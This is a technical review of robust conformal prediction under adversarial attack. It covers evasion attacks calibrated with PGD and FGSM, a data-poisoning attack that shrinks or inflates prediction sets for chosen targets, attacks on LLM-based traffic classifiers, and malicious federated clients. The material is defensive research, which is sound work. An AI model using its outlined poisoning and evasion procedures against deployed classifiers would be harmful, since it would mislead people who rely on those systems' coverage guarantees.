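A certificate accounts for the worst point in the perturbation ball, even if no practical attack would find it. A defender who accepts a weaker guarantee can often return smaller prediction sets and needs no certificate. This guarantee might hold only for attacks that the defender can reproduce, or only for most perturbations in the ball.

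### Attacking the calibration set

Suppose the defender expects ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, runs this attack on every calibration image, and computes the threshold from the resulting scores. If the attacker runs the same attack on the test image, all the images have gone through the same procedure, so they are exchangeable again and coverage is at least 1−α.

The procedure may use the network's weights and the true label, but it has to treat each image separately and can't depend on the threshold. If the attacker takes more steps or maximizes a different loss, the test score comes from a different distribution and the guarantee no longer holds.

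Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study a mild change in the attacker's method, where the calibration set and the test input face the same type of attack at different strengths, ε_cal and ε_test. Their main theorem is that coverage rises with ε_cal when ε_test is fixed.

For an attack that always finds the worst point in the ball, this follows without any calculation. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so each calibration score can only rise. The threshold then rises too, and every prediction set stays the same or grows. Qian and Xing instead approximate the size of the effect for attacks that follow the gradient. They assume that both strengths are small, that the network's probabilities change smoothly with the input, and that the true label's probability has a smooth density. To first order, their derivation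 gives

coverage ≈ 1 − α + (ε_cal − ε_test) · c · g

c is the average rate at which the attack raises scores near the threshold, and g is the density of clean scores there. The formula printed in the theorem has 2ε_test − ε_cal where the derivation gives ε_test, which doubles the effect but doesn't change its direction.

Suppose each colour step of 1/255 raises scores near the threshold by 0.01, and the score density there is 0.6. Each step of mismatch between the calibration and test attacks then changes coverage by 0.6 percentage points. A defender who aims for 90% coverage but accepts 87% to 93% can tolerate a mismatch of five steps either way, so calibrating at 8/255 would keep coverage in this band for test attacks from 3/255 to 13/255. A stronger calibration attack moves this range upwards without changing its length, as Qian and Xing prove in their second theorem.

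The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and MNIST, with a ResNet-50d and a vision transformer. The theory concerns ℓ2 attacks, but the experiments used FGSM, which takes a single gradient step in an ℓ∞ ball. For a transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the results match the theory well. With calibration at 8/255, coverage stayed between 87% and 93% for test attacks from 2/255 to 11/255. Calibrating at 16/255 shifted that range of test attacks to 11/255 through 20/255. The experiments themselves used a narrower band of 88% to 92%, and coverage stayed within it for test attacks from 4/255 to 10/255 when calibration was at 8/255. But the prediction sets contained about eight of the ten labels.

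Training on attacked images made the sets smaller, and in some cases it also broke the pattern. These are the results for the transformer on CIFAR-10 with calibration at 8/255:

| Strength of training attack | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, 8/255 | Coverage, 14/255 | Set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
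| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

In the last two rows, the weakest test attack does the most damage, probably because these networks learned to recognize the trace that a strong one-step attack leaves in an image and do worse when the trace is faint. Their coverage also fell as the calibration attack became stronger, contrary to the theorem. Under a test attack of 10/255, raising ε_cal from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 91.2% to 88.8% for the network trained at 12/255, and from 92.2% to 87.1% for the one trained at 16/255. Qian and Xing nevertheless describe the results as consistent with the theory across all models and datasets.

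The argument about larger balls doesn't apply to FGSM, which always takes its full step and can overshoot the worst point. Calibrating at 8/255 therefore doesn't protect against every attacker limited to 8/255. An attacker facing the network in the last row could choose 2/255. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version states only that coverage "can remain" within a chosen band. The method is suited to defending against an attacker who uses a known procedure at a roughly known strength, and the defender should check lower strengths as well as higher ones.

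Qian and Xing left RSCP out of the comparison because it lost coverage in early trials on CIFAR-100 with attacks of 8/255. This doesn't contradict RSCP's guarantee, because the ℓ2 norm of such an attack can be about 14 times the radius of 0.125 used in RSCP's own CIFAR tests.

### A quantile of quantiles

Instead of committing to one attack, a defender can ask for coverage of most perturbations in the ball. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, define this as

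P( y ∈ C(x + v) ) ≥ 1 − α

where v is a random perturbation of length at most r. The probability is over the clean example and v together, and v is independent of the example. Robust coverage would require the set to contain y for every v.

A defender could meet this definition by adding one random perturbation to each calibration image, since calibration and test images would then be exchangeable. The method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, aPRCP, separates the share of images it protects from the share of perturbations it covers for each of them:

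1. For each calibration image, draw many random perturbations and compute the true label's score under each.
2. Find the score that a share 1−α̃ of these do not exceed. This is the image's robust quantile.
3. Take a high quantile of the robust quantiles, at level 1−α+s, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, admit every label that scores at or below the threshold.

The two levels must satisfy (1−α̃)(1−α+s) = 1−α. For 90% coverage with α̃ = 0.05, the second level is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. With 20 perturbations per image, the robust quantile is the 19th smallest score. With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 95th smallest robust quantile. On about 95% of images, the set then contains the true label for at least 95% of perturbations. Setting s to zero would require covering every perturbation, so the defender would again have to look for the worst case.

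The coverage theorem uses exact quantiles. Estimating them adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of images or perturbations. The method works with any score, doesn't require a bound on how far the score can move, and needs only one model run for each new image.

Ghosh and colleagues compared aPRCP with the original RSCP, which doesn't correct for sampling error. They targeted 90% coverage, with ℓ2 radii of 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. Under random perturbations, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target for networks trained on clean images. RSCP exceeded it by a wide margin, and its sets with the APS score averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. With α̃ = 0.1, aPRCP stayed close to 90% coverage, and its sets had about 20 fewer labels than RSCP's on both datasets.

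The set sizes aren't directly comparable, because RSCP aims for a stronger guarantee that covers every perturbation in the ball. The setting α̃ = 0.1 also doesn't fit the theorem. For a 90% target, it makes the second level 0.90/0.90, or 100%, which no finite threshold can guarantee. An infinite threshold would include every label, and the sets were much smaller than that, so the experiments must have used a lower level, for which the theorem guarantees less than 90% coverage.

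The guarantee is weak against an attacker who chooses the perturbation. Suppose that for every image, 95% of the perturbations in the ball leave the true label in the prediction set and 5% remove it. Random perturbations then cause a miss 5% of the time, while an attacker who can find the harmful ones causes a miss every time.

With images, the harmful share of perturbations can be far smaller than 5% and still be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose a score rises steadily in one direction and doesn't change in any other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random perturbation of length r typically moves it only about r/55 in that direction. If the best attack of length r raises the score by 0.20, then 95% of random perturbations of the same length raise it by less than 0.006. A defender who samples perturbations would barely raise the threshold, while an attacker with the gradient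 would move directly in the harmful direction.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a result for perturbations that follow a different distribution at test time than in calibration. The defender lowers α̃ by d, the difference between the two distributions. Their condition bounds the difference at each single perturbation, but the proof works only if d bounds the difference over every set of perturbations, as total variation distance does. At a 90% target, d can be at most 0.1. The result therefore can't cover an attacker who always uses the same perturbation if the calibration perturbations come from a continuous distribution, because the distance is then 1.

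A worst-case variant of aPRCP was also tested, using networks trained on noisy images. Under PGD-type attacks, its coverage was within two percentage points of the target, and its sets had over ten fewer labels than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The theorem on random perturbations doesn't guarantee this coverage, which was measured only for those attacks. Probabilistic robustness suits sensor noise or transmission errors, which aren't designed to fool the model.

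### A game over a list of attacks

If the attacker can choose from several known attacks, the defender has to choose a model and a threshold without knowing which attack will be used. Luo and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and first applied the idea to medical images in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024).

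The attacker picks an attack from the list, which may include leaving the image alone. The defender picks one of several networks, most trained to resist a particular attack. The attacker's payoff is the average set size. For each network, the defender attacks a calibration set with each method in turn, computes a threshold for each attack, and keeps the highest. To fill in the payoff table, the defender measures the average set size for every pairing of network and attack on separate evaluation data.

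Suppose there are two networks and two attacks, with these average set sizes:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 4 |
| Network B | 5 | 3 |

A defender who always uses A gets four labels on average, because the attacker responds with attack 2. Always using B gives five. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B for each image, the average is 3.5 whichever attack comes. The attacker can guarantee the same average by using attack 1 a quarter of the time and attack 2 otherwise. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

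The coverage proof doesn't depend on the equilibrium. Calibrating a network on any listed attack gives a threshold with enough coverage against that attack, and the method uses the highest of these thresholds. Every network therefore has coverage of at least 1−α against every listed attack, and so does a random choice among the networks. The game is used only to choose the valid network with the smallest sets in the worst case.

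The proof guarantees coverage for each attack separately, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses a different attack for each image. With five attacks and a 90% target, such an attacker could reduce coverage to 50%. PERCP, Carlevaro and colleagues' method, avoids this by calibrating on the worst listed attack for each image.

The 2024 version used clean images and four attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. On OrganAMNIST, a set of small abdominal CT images in 11 classes, an undefended ResNet-18 needed 8.9 labels on average to reach 90% coverage under PGD, while a network trained on PGD examples needed 1.4. When the defender had to prepare for all five conditions, the trained network's sets under PGD grew only to 1.6 labels, but the undefended network's sets on clean images grew from 1.3 labels to 5.0, and their coverage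 rose to 99.7%. The equilibrium often put all its weight on one robust network, in which case the defender had no need to randomize.

Some results were inconsistent with the proof. For one of the four scores tested, coverage with the trained networks was between 80% and 90% when the defender prepared for all attacks. The largest shortfalls are too big for sampling error to explain, so the experiments probably computed calibration and test scores differently. The attacker in the game also computes perturbations on the undefended network, so the list of attacks doesn't include attacking the trained network directly.

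Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, extended the experiments to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They report that the networks chosen at equilibrium reached the target coverage on all three with the smallest sets. This comparison covers only the networks and attacks in the game, so a network that the defender never considered might do better. The defence suits an attacker who chooses one known attack, or a random mix of them, regardless of the image.

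### Calibration with valid network traffic

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* applies the same idea to network traffic. For each calibration record, the method draws a random change to the features the attacker controls, runs the correction step that recalculates dependent quantities, and scores the result. Skipping that step would break exchangeability, because only the attacked records would then be internally consistent.

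When the test perturbations came from the same distribution, coverage was between 94% and 97% on all three datasets, against a 95% target. The prediction sets contained little more than one label on HIKARI, but 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible labels on CIC-IDS. The perturbed model ranked the true label among its top two for only 59% of CIC-IDS records, and changing the threshold doesn't improve that ranking.

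Coverage was also lower for some classes than the average. In HIKARI, it was 48% for one rare class of attack traffic. Computing a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest class coverage to 98% on HIKARI and from 60% to 94% on CIC-IDS, but it made the prediction sets larger on HIKARI.

If the attacker changes method, the coverage guarantee falls by the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the attacked scores. The defender can't know this distance before the attack, and a loss of coverage observed afterwards gives only a lower bound on it. In one test on CIC-IDS, the attacker used a separate XGBoost model to pick the most harmful of 20 random perturbations. This made the language model wrong on 66% to 72% of the records it had classified correctly, but coverage stayed close to 95%. When the attacker instead picked perturbations by querying the language model's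 scores, coverage fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B, and the drop was more than twice as large for Qwen3-8B. Calibration on random traffic changes therefore suits defense against an attacker who perturbs blindly. It also worked in this test against an attacker who used a substitute model, although no theorem guarantees this.

Against an attacker who can query the model, the paper instead proposes calculating the score only from features that the attacker can't change. The perturbed record then has the same score as the clean one for every label, so the prediction set is the same. This holds for every perturbation in the threat model, even if the attacker knows the weights, the threshold and the true label.

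Some features the attacker doesn't set directly, such as the packet rate, depend on ones the attacker does set, so they have to be dropped too. The paper finds these dependent features by making random changes to sample records and discarding every feature whose value changes. On RT-IoT, five of the 20 features in the original description remained, including the connection's duration and the number of packets the other side sent back.

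Across three language models, all 180 attack attempts left the model's input unchanged, and coverage stayed at its clean level. With the full set of features, the same attack had reduced coverage almost to zero. However, removing features lowered accuracy on clean traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%. Removing only the directly controlled features kept accuracy at 94%, but the attack then lowered coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

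The guarantee is exact only if the list of untouchable features is right. The paper acknowledges that random probing can miss a dependency. The remaining features may not be untouchable either, since an attacker can lengthen a connection by pausing between packets and can change how much the other side sends back by sending different requests.

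## Poisoned and corrupted calibration data

The defences against evasion all rely on a threshold that gives the intended coverage on clean inputs. An attacker who can alter the calibration set can move this threshold, which affects every later prediction.

### How far a few points can move the threshold

With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. An attacker who replaces the highest 50 scores (5%) with very low ones lowers the threshold to the original 851st smallest score. This reduces coverage on clean inputs to about 85%, as in the earlier example with 99 scores.

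Most of the damage comes from removing the high scores. If the attacker only deletes them, the threshold becomes the 856th of the original 1,000 scores and coverage is 85.5%. If the attacker only adds 50 low scores, the threshold becomes the original 896th score and coverage is 89.5%.

Once an attacker controls a tenth of a calibration set of 1,000 scores, they can make every prediction set include every label. Replacing 100 low scores with the maximum score puts a planted score in 901st place, which sets the threshold. Attacks on coverage lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point for each replaced score.

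A defender who knows that at most 50 scores are false can use the 951st smallest score instead. Whichever 50 the attacker replaced, this score is at least as high as the 901st smallest in the clean data, so coverage is at least 90%. But the attacker can then make every prediction set trivial by planting only 50 maximum scores.

### Random contamination does less harm

Robust statistics often uses a milder model, due to Peter Huber, in which each calibration example has probability ε of coming from some other distribution. That distribution can be anything, but the affected examples are random. Barber and colleagues prove that if the examples are independent and the test example is clean, the miss rate is at most α/(1−ε), which is about 10.5% when α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

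In the worst case, all the contaminating scores lie below the threshold q. If F is the distribution function of the clean scores, then

(1−ε) · F(q) + ε = 1−α

and the miss rate, 1−F(q), is α/(1−ε). The attacker in the first example also replaces 5% of the scores with low ones but reaches a miss rate of about 15%. Random contamination hits only about five of the 100 highest scores, while the attacker picks 50 of them. Picking points by their scores also breaks the independence that the bound requires.

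Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, bound coverage from both sides. With G for the distribution function of the contaminating scores and q for the threshold from the contaminated data, clean coverage lies between

1−α − ε · E[G(q) − F(q)] and 1−α + 1/(n+1) + ε · E[F(q) − G(q)]

Setting G(q) to 1 in the lower bound recovers Barber and colleagues' result. A simpler version replaces both differences with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between F and G at any point. At ε = 0.05, this version guarantees only 85% coverage if the two distributions don't overlap, but more than 89.5% if the distance is below about 0.105.

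The bounds also show which way coverage moves. If contaminating scores tend to be higher than clean ones, coverage stays at or above the target and the sets grow. Clarkson and colleagues tested this with a linear regression in which a fraction of the examples had wider or narrower noise than the rest. Coverage was above the target with the wider noise and below it with the narrower noise. Gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point therefore tend to make intervals too long, while examples that are unusually easy to predict make them too short.

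### How long the intervals can become

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, calculate the exact worst case for the length of regression intervals. With the absolute residual as the score and unlimited calibration data, the threshold under contamination δ lies between two quantiles of the clean scores, at the levels

(1−α−δ)/(1−δ) and (1−α)/(1−δ)

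A contaminating distribution that puts all its scores at zero produces the lower value, and one that puts them all far out in the tail produces the upper. If the clean errors follow a standard normal distribution and α = 0.1, the formulas give these lengths:

| Contaminated share | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 5% | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 9% | 3.20 | 5.09 |
| 9.9% | 3.19 | 6.52 |
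| 10% | 3.19 | no limit |

The limit disappears at δ = α for the same reason that 100 planted scores out of 1,000 are enough to make every set trivial.

Contaminated training data instead change the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues assume that replacing a fraction δ of the training examples changes no prediction by more than Lδ, for some constant L. The interval length then changes by at most about 2Lδ, apart from sampling error. The assumption holds for regularized linear quantile regression, for which they calculate L. In their simulations, with 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration examples, the length changed steadily as training contamination grew, but rose sharply as calibration contamination approached 10%. On a dataset of abalone ages, more natural contamination, such as shifted means and heavier tails, mostly had less effect than planted extreme scores.

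A defender can restore coverage under Huber contamination by calibrating with α(1−δ) instead of α. Zhang and colleagues prove that no weaker correction works for every distribution, even with large calibration sets. With 1,000 scores, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold becomes the 906th smallest score. Protecting against an attacker who picks the 50 corrupted points requires the 951st.

### When wrong labels only make the sets larger

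Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. In a talk titled *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Romano (2023) cites an analysis of ten widely used datasets that found 3.4% of labels wrong on average and 6% in ImageNet. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in a paper of the same title that ordinary conformal prediction still covers the correct label unless the noise is adversarial.

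Wrong labels in the calibration data tend to raise coverage, because a wrong label usually fits the input worse than the correct one. Suppose the target coverage is 90%, so the threshold is the 901st smallest of 1,000 calibration scores. If 50 of the labels are wrong and all of them score above the threshold, the threshold is also the 901st smallest of the 950 correctly labelled scores, and coverage of correct labels is about 94.7%. In regression, noise that spreads the recorded answers more widely has a similar effect, because it increases the residuals. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) develops the conditions under which label noise has this effect.

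Noise can also lower the scores, for example when annotators see the model's top suggestion and tend to accept it. In the running example, recording a photograph of a dog as a cat lowers its calibration score from 0.68 to 0.50. If this happens to enough difficult photographs, the threshold falls and coverage of the correct labels drops below the target, even without an attack. Einbinder and colleagues show that the defender can adjust the threshold to account for the noise if it can move scores only by a bounded amount.

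Even noise added without malicious intent can make the prediction sets too large to be useful. Suppose the system replaces 20% of labels with random ones, for instance to protect privacy, and the model is almost perfect. To cover 90% of the recorded labels, the sets have to contain nearly all of the correct labels and about half of the random ones. On a task with 100 classes, the average set has about 50 labels.

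If the defender knows the noise rate ε, this is avoidable. Let F̃(t) be the share of recorded labels that score at most t, and R(t) the share of all possible labels that do. The defender can measure R(t) without knowing any correct label, and recover the clean distribution as

F(t) = ( F̃(t) − ε · R(t) ) / (1−ε)

*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to remove the coverage gap in online prediction with uniform noise. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) instead estimates each calibration example's clean score from its noisy one. Clarkson and colleagues also propose an adjustment for classification, which brought coverage closer to the target and gave smaller sets than ordinary calibration on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. A correction for uniform noise doesn't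 protect against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, because those flips don't follow the assumed pattern.

### Poisoning the training data to change confidence

An attacker can manipulate prediction sets by poisoning the training data, without changing the calibration data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that alter training images to make the model too confident or too uncertain about chosen target images. An overconfidence attack shrinks the targets' prediction sets, so a doctor who reviews only images with several candidate diagnoses would skip the targets. An underconfidence attack enlarges the sets. In both cases, the attacker tries to keep the predicted labels and overall coverage unchanged to avoid detection.

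In the main setting, the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights or training data and can't alter test images. The attacker can slip a limited number of altered images into the training data and has a similar dataset on which to train a substitute model. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker replaces the size of the targets' sets with a smooth measure of how far the scores of selected labels lie from the calibration scores.
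2. The attacker computes how the substitute model's weights would have to change to improve this measure.
3. The attacker alters the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the weights in that direction.

This avoids retraining the model after every adjustment. The victim model will end training with different weights from the substitute's, so Li and colleagues optimize the images against the weights near the substitute's for which the attack works worst.

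The poisoned images were tested on newly trained networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. On CIFAR-10 with the HPS score, the targets' prediction sets contained 2.0 labels on average before poisoning. Poisoning 2% of the training images reduced this average by 46% (a 50% reduction would leave a single label). Adding random noise to the same share of images reduced it by less than 32%. The attack took 19 minutes to prepare. A more exact calculation increased the reduction to 48% but took just over six hours.

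Overall coverage stayed close to that of the unpoisoned model, as expected with clean calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for the targets.

Li and colleagues also tried three existing defences against training poisoning. MaxUp trains on the worst of several random variations of each image, adversarial poisoning trains on images that the defender has poisoned, and EPIC removes training images whose gradients look suspicious. The table gives the reduction in set size for four conformal methods, including RAPS, a variant of APS that favours smaller sets.

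| Defence | HPS | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 54% | 49% |
| MaxUp | 34% | 32% | 49% | 26% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 39% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
| EPIC | 38% | 33% | 42% | 38% |

Two of these defences roughly halved the attack's effect on RSCP, although Li and colleagues call them ineffective. Without the defences, RSCP was as vulnerable as the other methods. Its bound limits the effect of perturbing a test image when the model is fixed, but this attack changes the model.

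Scholten and Günnemann point out that training poisoning can also reduce overall coverage if the attacker knows the calibration set. For example, an attacker could add copies of the calibration images to the training data. The model would memorize them and assign them lower scores than new images, so the threshold would be too low.

### Votes from separate parts of the data

Scholten and Günnemann's reliable prediction sets (RPS) are designed so that no attack can remove a label from a set (coverage reliability) or add one (size reliability). The method divides the data into parts so that each inserted, deleted or relabelled example affects only one part.

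To guard against training poisoning, the defender trains a separate classifier on each of k_t parts. A hash of the input, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, decides which part each example goes to. If the split depended on the order of the data, one inserted example could shift all the others into different parts. Let π_y(x) be the share of classifiers that vote for label y. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here, the score is

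s(x, y) = 1 − exp(π_y(x)) / (sum over all labels k of exp(π_k(x)))

Using the vote shares directly gave overly large sets, partly because every label without votes would have the same score. If more than 10% of true labels received no votes, every label would pass the threshold. The exponential formula gives labels without votes slightly different scores, depending on how divided the classifiers are.

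To guard against calibration poisoning, the defender divides the calibration set into k_c parts in the same way. Each part produces its own threshold and prediction set. The final set contains the labels that appear in more than τ of these sets, where τ comes from a binomial distribution. For 22 parts and a 90% coverage target, τ is 17, so a label must appear in at least 18 sets.

The coverage proof uses a binomial distribution, which treats the votes as independent, but they all concern the same test example. Suppose each of the 22 parts has nine scores, the minimum for a finite threshold. Each threshold is then the highest score in its part and gives 90% coverage on average. To get 18 votes, the true label must score no higher than the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. For continuous scores, this happens only about 84% of the time. The shortfall shrinks as the parts grow, and measured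 coverage was 90.2% in the experiments, which had about 45 examples per part.

### What the certificates guarantee

The certificate for calibration poisoning relies on the fact that an attacker who makes r_c changes can alter at most r_c votes. A label with m votes stays in the set if m − r_c > τ, and a label outside the set stays out if m + r_c ≤ τ. With 22 parts, a label with all 22 votes is guaranteed to stay in the set after four changes but not after five, and a label with no votes is guaranteed to stay out after up to 17. Each part must also be large enough to give a finite threshold even after the attacker deletes r_c examples from it.

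When an attacker poisons the training data, each change can alter one classifier and so move one vote per image. Suppose 60 of 100 classifiers vote for cat and 40 for dog on a ten-class task. Four changes can reduce the votes for cat to 56 and raise its score from 0.839 to 0.845. The changes can also alter the calibration scores, so the defender computes the lowest threshold that could result. The prediction set is coverage reliable if all its labels would still be included in the worst case. This test is cautious because it assumes the attacker can corrupt different classifiers for different images.

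Scholten and Günnemann tested RPS on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target:

| Attack on | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Set size | Changes | Coverage-reliable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training data | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31% |

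Under calibration poisoning, more than 87% of sets were still size reliable after 15 changes. The average size was 0.94, so at least 6% of these sets were empty. An empty set counts as coverage reliable because it contains no label that could be removed.

An ordinary threshold also withstands a few changes well. Four changes to 1,000 calibration examples can lower it by at most four ranks, which puts only about 0.4% of true labels at risk. The majority vote left up to 7% of sets without a certificate against the same attack. Splitting the calibration data may therefore weaken the protection of coverage.

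Splitting the training data provides a guarantee against poisoning that an ordinary threshold can't, but it substantially reduces accuracy. With 100 parts, each classifier learns from only about 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which helps explain why the prediction sets contain more than three labels. Scholten and Günnemann acknowledge that accuracy drops further on larger tasks such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Computing the certificates takes at most about a minute, so most of the computing time goes into training.

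### Bounding the clean threshold

Zargarbashi and colleagues use the calibration set without splitting it. Their method, CAS, finds the highest threshold given by any clean calibration set that an attacker could have turned into the observed one by changing at most k examples. The real clean set is one of these, so this threshold is at least as high as the clean one, and coverage on clean inputs is at least 1−α. CAS also protects against evasion.

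For poisoned features, a smoothing certificate gives an upper bound on each example's clean score. For poisoned labels, the bound is the highest score of any label on that image. The defender then calculates how far the threshold could rise if at most k scores rose to their bounds.

With 1,000 scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is at least t exactly when 100 or more scores are at least t. Suppose 70 of the observed scores are 0.80 or higher, and k is 30. The clean threshold could have been 0.80 if at least 30 of the other examples have limits of 0.80 or more, but it must have been lower if only 20 do. Zargarbashi and colleagues solve the problem in a few minutes with standard mixed-integer linear programming software.

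The results for flipped labels on CIFAR-10 are as follows. The set sizes are for a calibration set that nobody has poisoned.

| Labels flipped (k) | Coverage under attack, ordinary threshold | Coverage under attack, robust threshold | Set size, robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

These losses are larger than expected, because one flipped label can move the threshold by only one rank, or about one percentage point of coverage with 100 calibration examples. For one flip to lower coverage by 2.5 points, the set would need to have about 40 examples, but the paper describes sets of 100 to 150. One or two flips in a set of 1,000 would have a negligible effect.

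For poisoned features, the set size depends mainly on how many examples the attacker can alter. With three altered images, the sets had 1.84 labels on average at an ℓ2 radius of 0.12 and 1.76 at 0.25. The radius hardly matters in this case because three images can move the threshold by at most three ranks, and the slightly smaller sets at the larger radius must reflect random variation. If the attacker can alter every calibration image, the averages rise to 3.17 and 7.32. The correction for sampling error in the smoothed scores accounts for about a fifth of the first average and two fifths of the second. Label poisoning needs no such correction because it doesn't involve smoothing.

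### Which changes each result covers

| Work | Permitted changes | Limit | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues, Clarkson and colleagues | Any change to randomly selected calibration examples | Share ε | Average coverage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any change to randomly selected training or calibration examples | Share of each | Interval length |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Features within a ball, or labels, of chosen calibration examples | k examples | Average coverage |
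| Scholten and Günnemann | Insertions, deletions and label flips in training and calibration data | Separate numbers for each | Labels in individual sets |

The right threat model depends on the attacker's access. A dishonest annotator can flip labels but not add images, which fits either of the certified methods. Someone who can submit new records to a hospital database can insert examples, which CAS doesn't allow for. An attacker who slightly alters every calibration image exceeds Scholten and Günnemann's limit, which applies however small the changes are. CAS can cover this attack if the alterations stay inside the ball.

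CAS keeps average coverage at the target but doesn't limit how much an attacker can enlarge the sets. RPS certifies individual sets against gaining or losing labels, but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage after an attack. For example, if measured coverage starts at 90.2% and 93% of the sets are coverage reliable, an attack could remove the true labels from the other 7% and lower coverage to about 83%.

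Of the two certified methods, only RPS covers poisoned training data, and its certificates for CIFAR-10 cover far fewer changes than the attacks that Li and colleagues tested. Their smallest attack budget was 0.5% of the training images, or more than 200 images, while RPS certifies only about a third of the prediction sets against four changes. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer defence from 2026, EnCP, which also divides the data and takes votes to limit the effect of poisoned training or calibration examples.

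## Malicious clients in federated calibration

When several institutions calibrate a model together, each scores its own records and sends the server only summaries. The server can't check labels or bound the scores of individual examples, so most defences against poisoned calibration data don't apply. It can still compare the clients' summaries with one another.

### One threshold from many clients

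In federated conformal prediction, exchangeability can fail even when every client is honest. A children's hospital and a cancer centre, for example, see different patients, so their pooled records aren't exchangeable with a new patient's. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, replace exchangeability with a weaker condition, partial exchangeability. Under this condition, the new example comes from one of the clients and only has to be exchangeable with that client's calibration examples.

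Suppose K clients hold N calibration examples in total, and a client with n_k of them supplies the new example with probability proportional to n_k + 1. If the server takes the ⌈(1−α)(N+K)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α + K/(N+K). With ten clients of 100 examples each and a 90% target, the threshold is the 909th smallest of 1,000 scores, and coverage is between 90% and 91%. These figures are averages over clients, so a client such as a hospital with unusually difficult cases may get lower coverage. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) aims for coverage within chosen groups instead.

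In the method of Lu and colleagues, each client sends a sketch of its scores, such as a T-Digest, from which the server estimates quantiles of the pooled scores. This uses less bandwidth and reveals less about patients than sending every score. If the estimated rank is off by a share ε of the examples, the coverage guarantee weakens by about ε. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) needs only one round of communication, because each client sends a quantile of its scores and the server computes a quantile of those.

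### Three kinds of false report

A malicious client can report scores near zero, report the maximum score, or add noise to its real scores.

Suppose three of ten equal clients report only zeros. The server looks for the value that 90% of the reported scores don't exceed. The zeros already supply 30%, so the other 60% must come from the honest clients, who hold 70% of the scores. The threshold therefore covers (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 86%, of honest examples. For a malicious share m, honest coverage is

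(1 − α − m) / (1 − m)

This matches the worst case for random contamination, because a client can falsify only its own scores and can't remove other clients' highest scores.

Kang and colleagues measured the effect on five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, PathMNIST (tissue images) and SHHS (sleep stages from brain recordings). They gave the clients different mixes of data. The results are close to the formula, though often slightly below it:

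| Clients reporting low scores | Coverage by the formula | Measured coverage, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% | 88.7–89.2% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 85.7–87.6% |
| 30% | 85.7% | 84.4–86.4% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 80.5–83.7% |

Inflating the prediction sets takes fewer malicious clients than lowering coverage. Half of the clients would have to report zeros to bring coverage down to 80%. If two of the ten report the maximum, their reports make up the top 20% of the scores, so the threshold falls among them and every set includes every label. With 100 examples per client, one malicious client is enough, because the server uses the 909th smallest score as the threshold and the nine honest clients supply only 900. When 10% of clients reported the maximum in the experiments, the CIFAR-10 sets averaged 8.8 of the ten labels.

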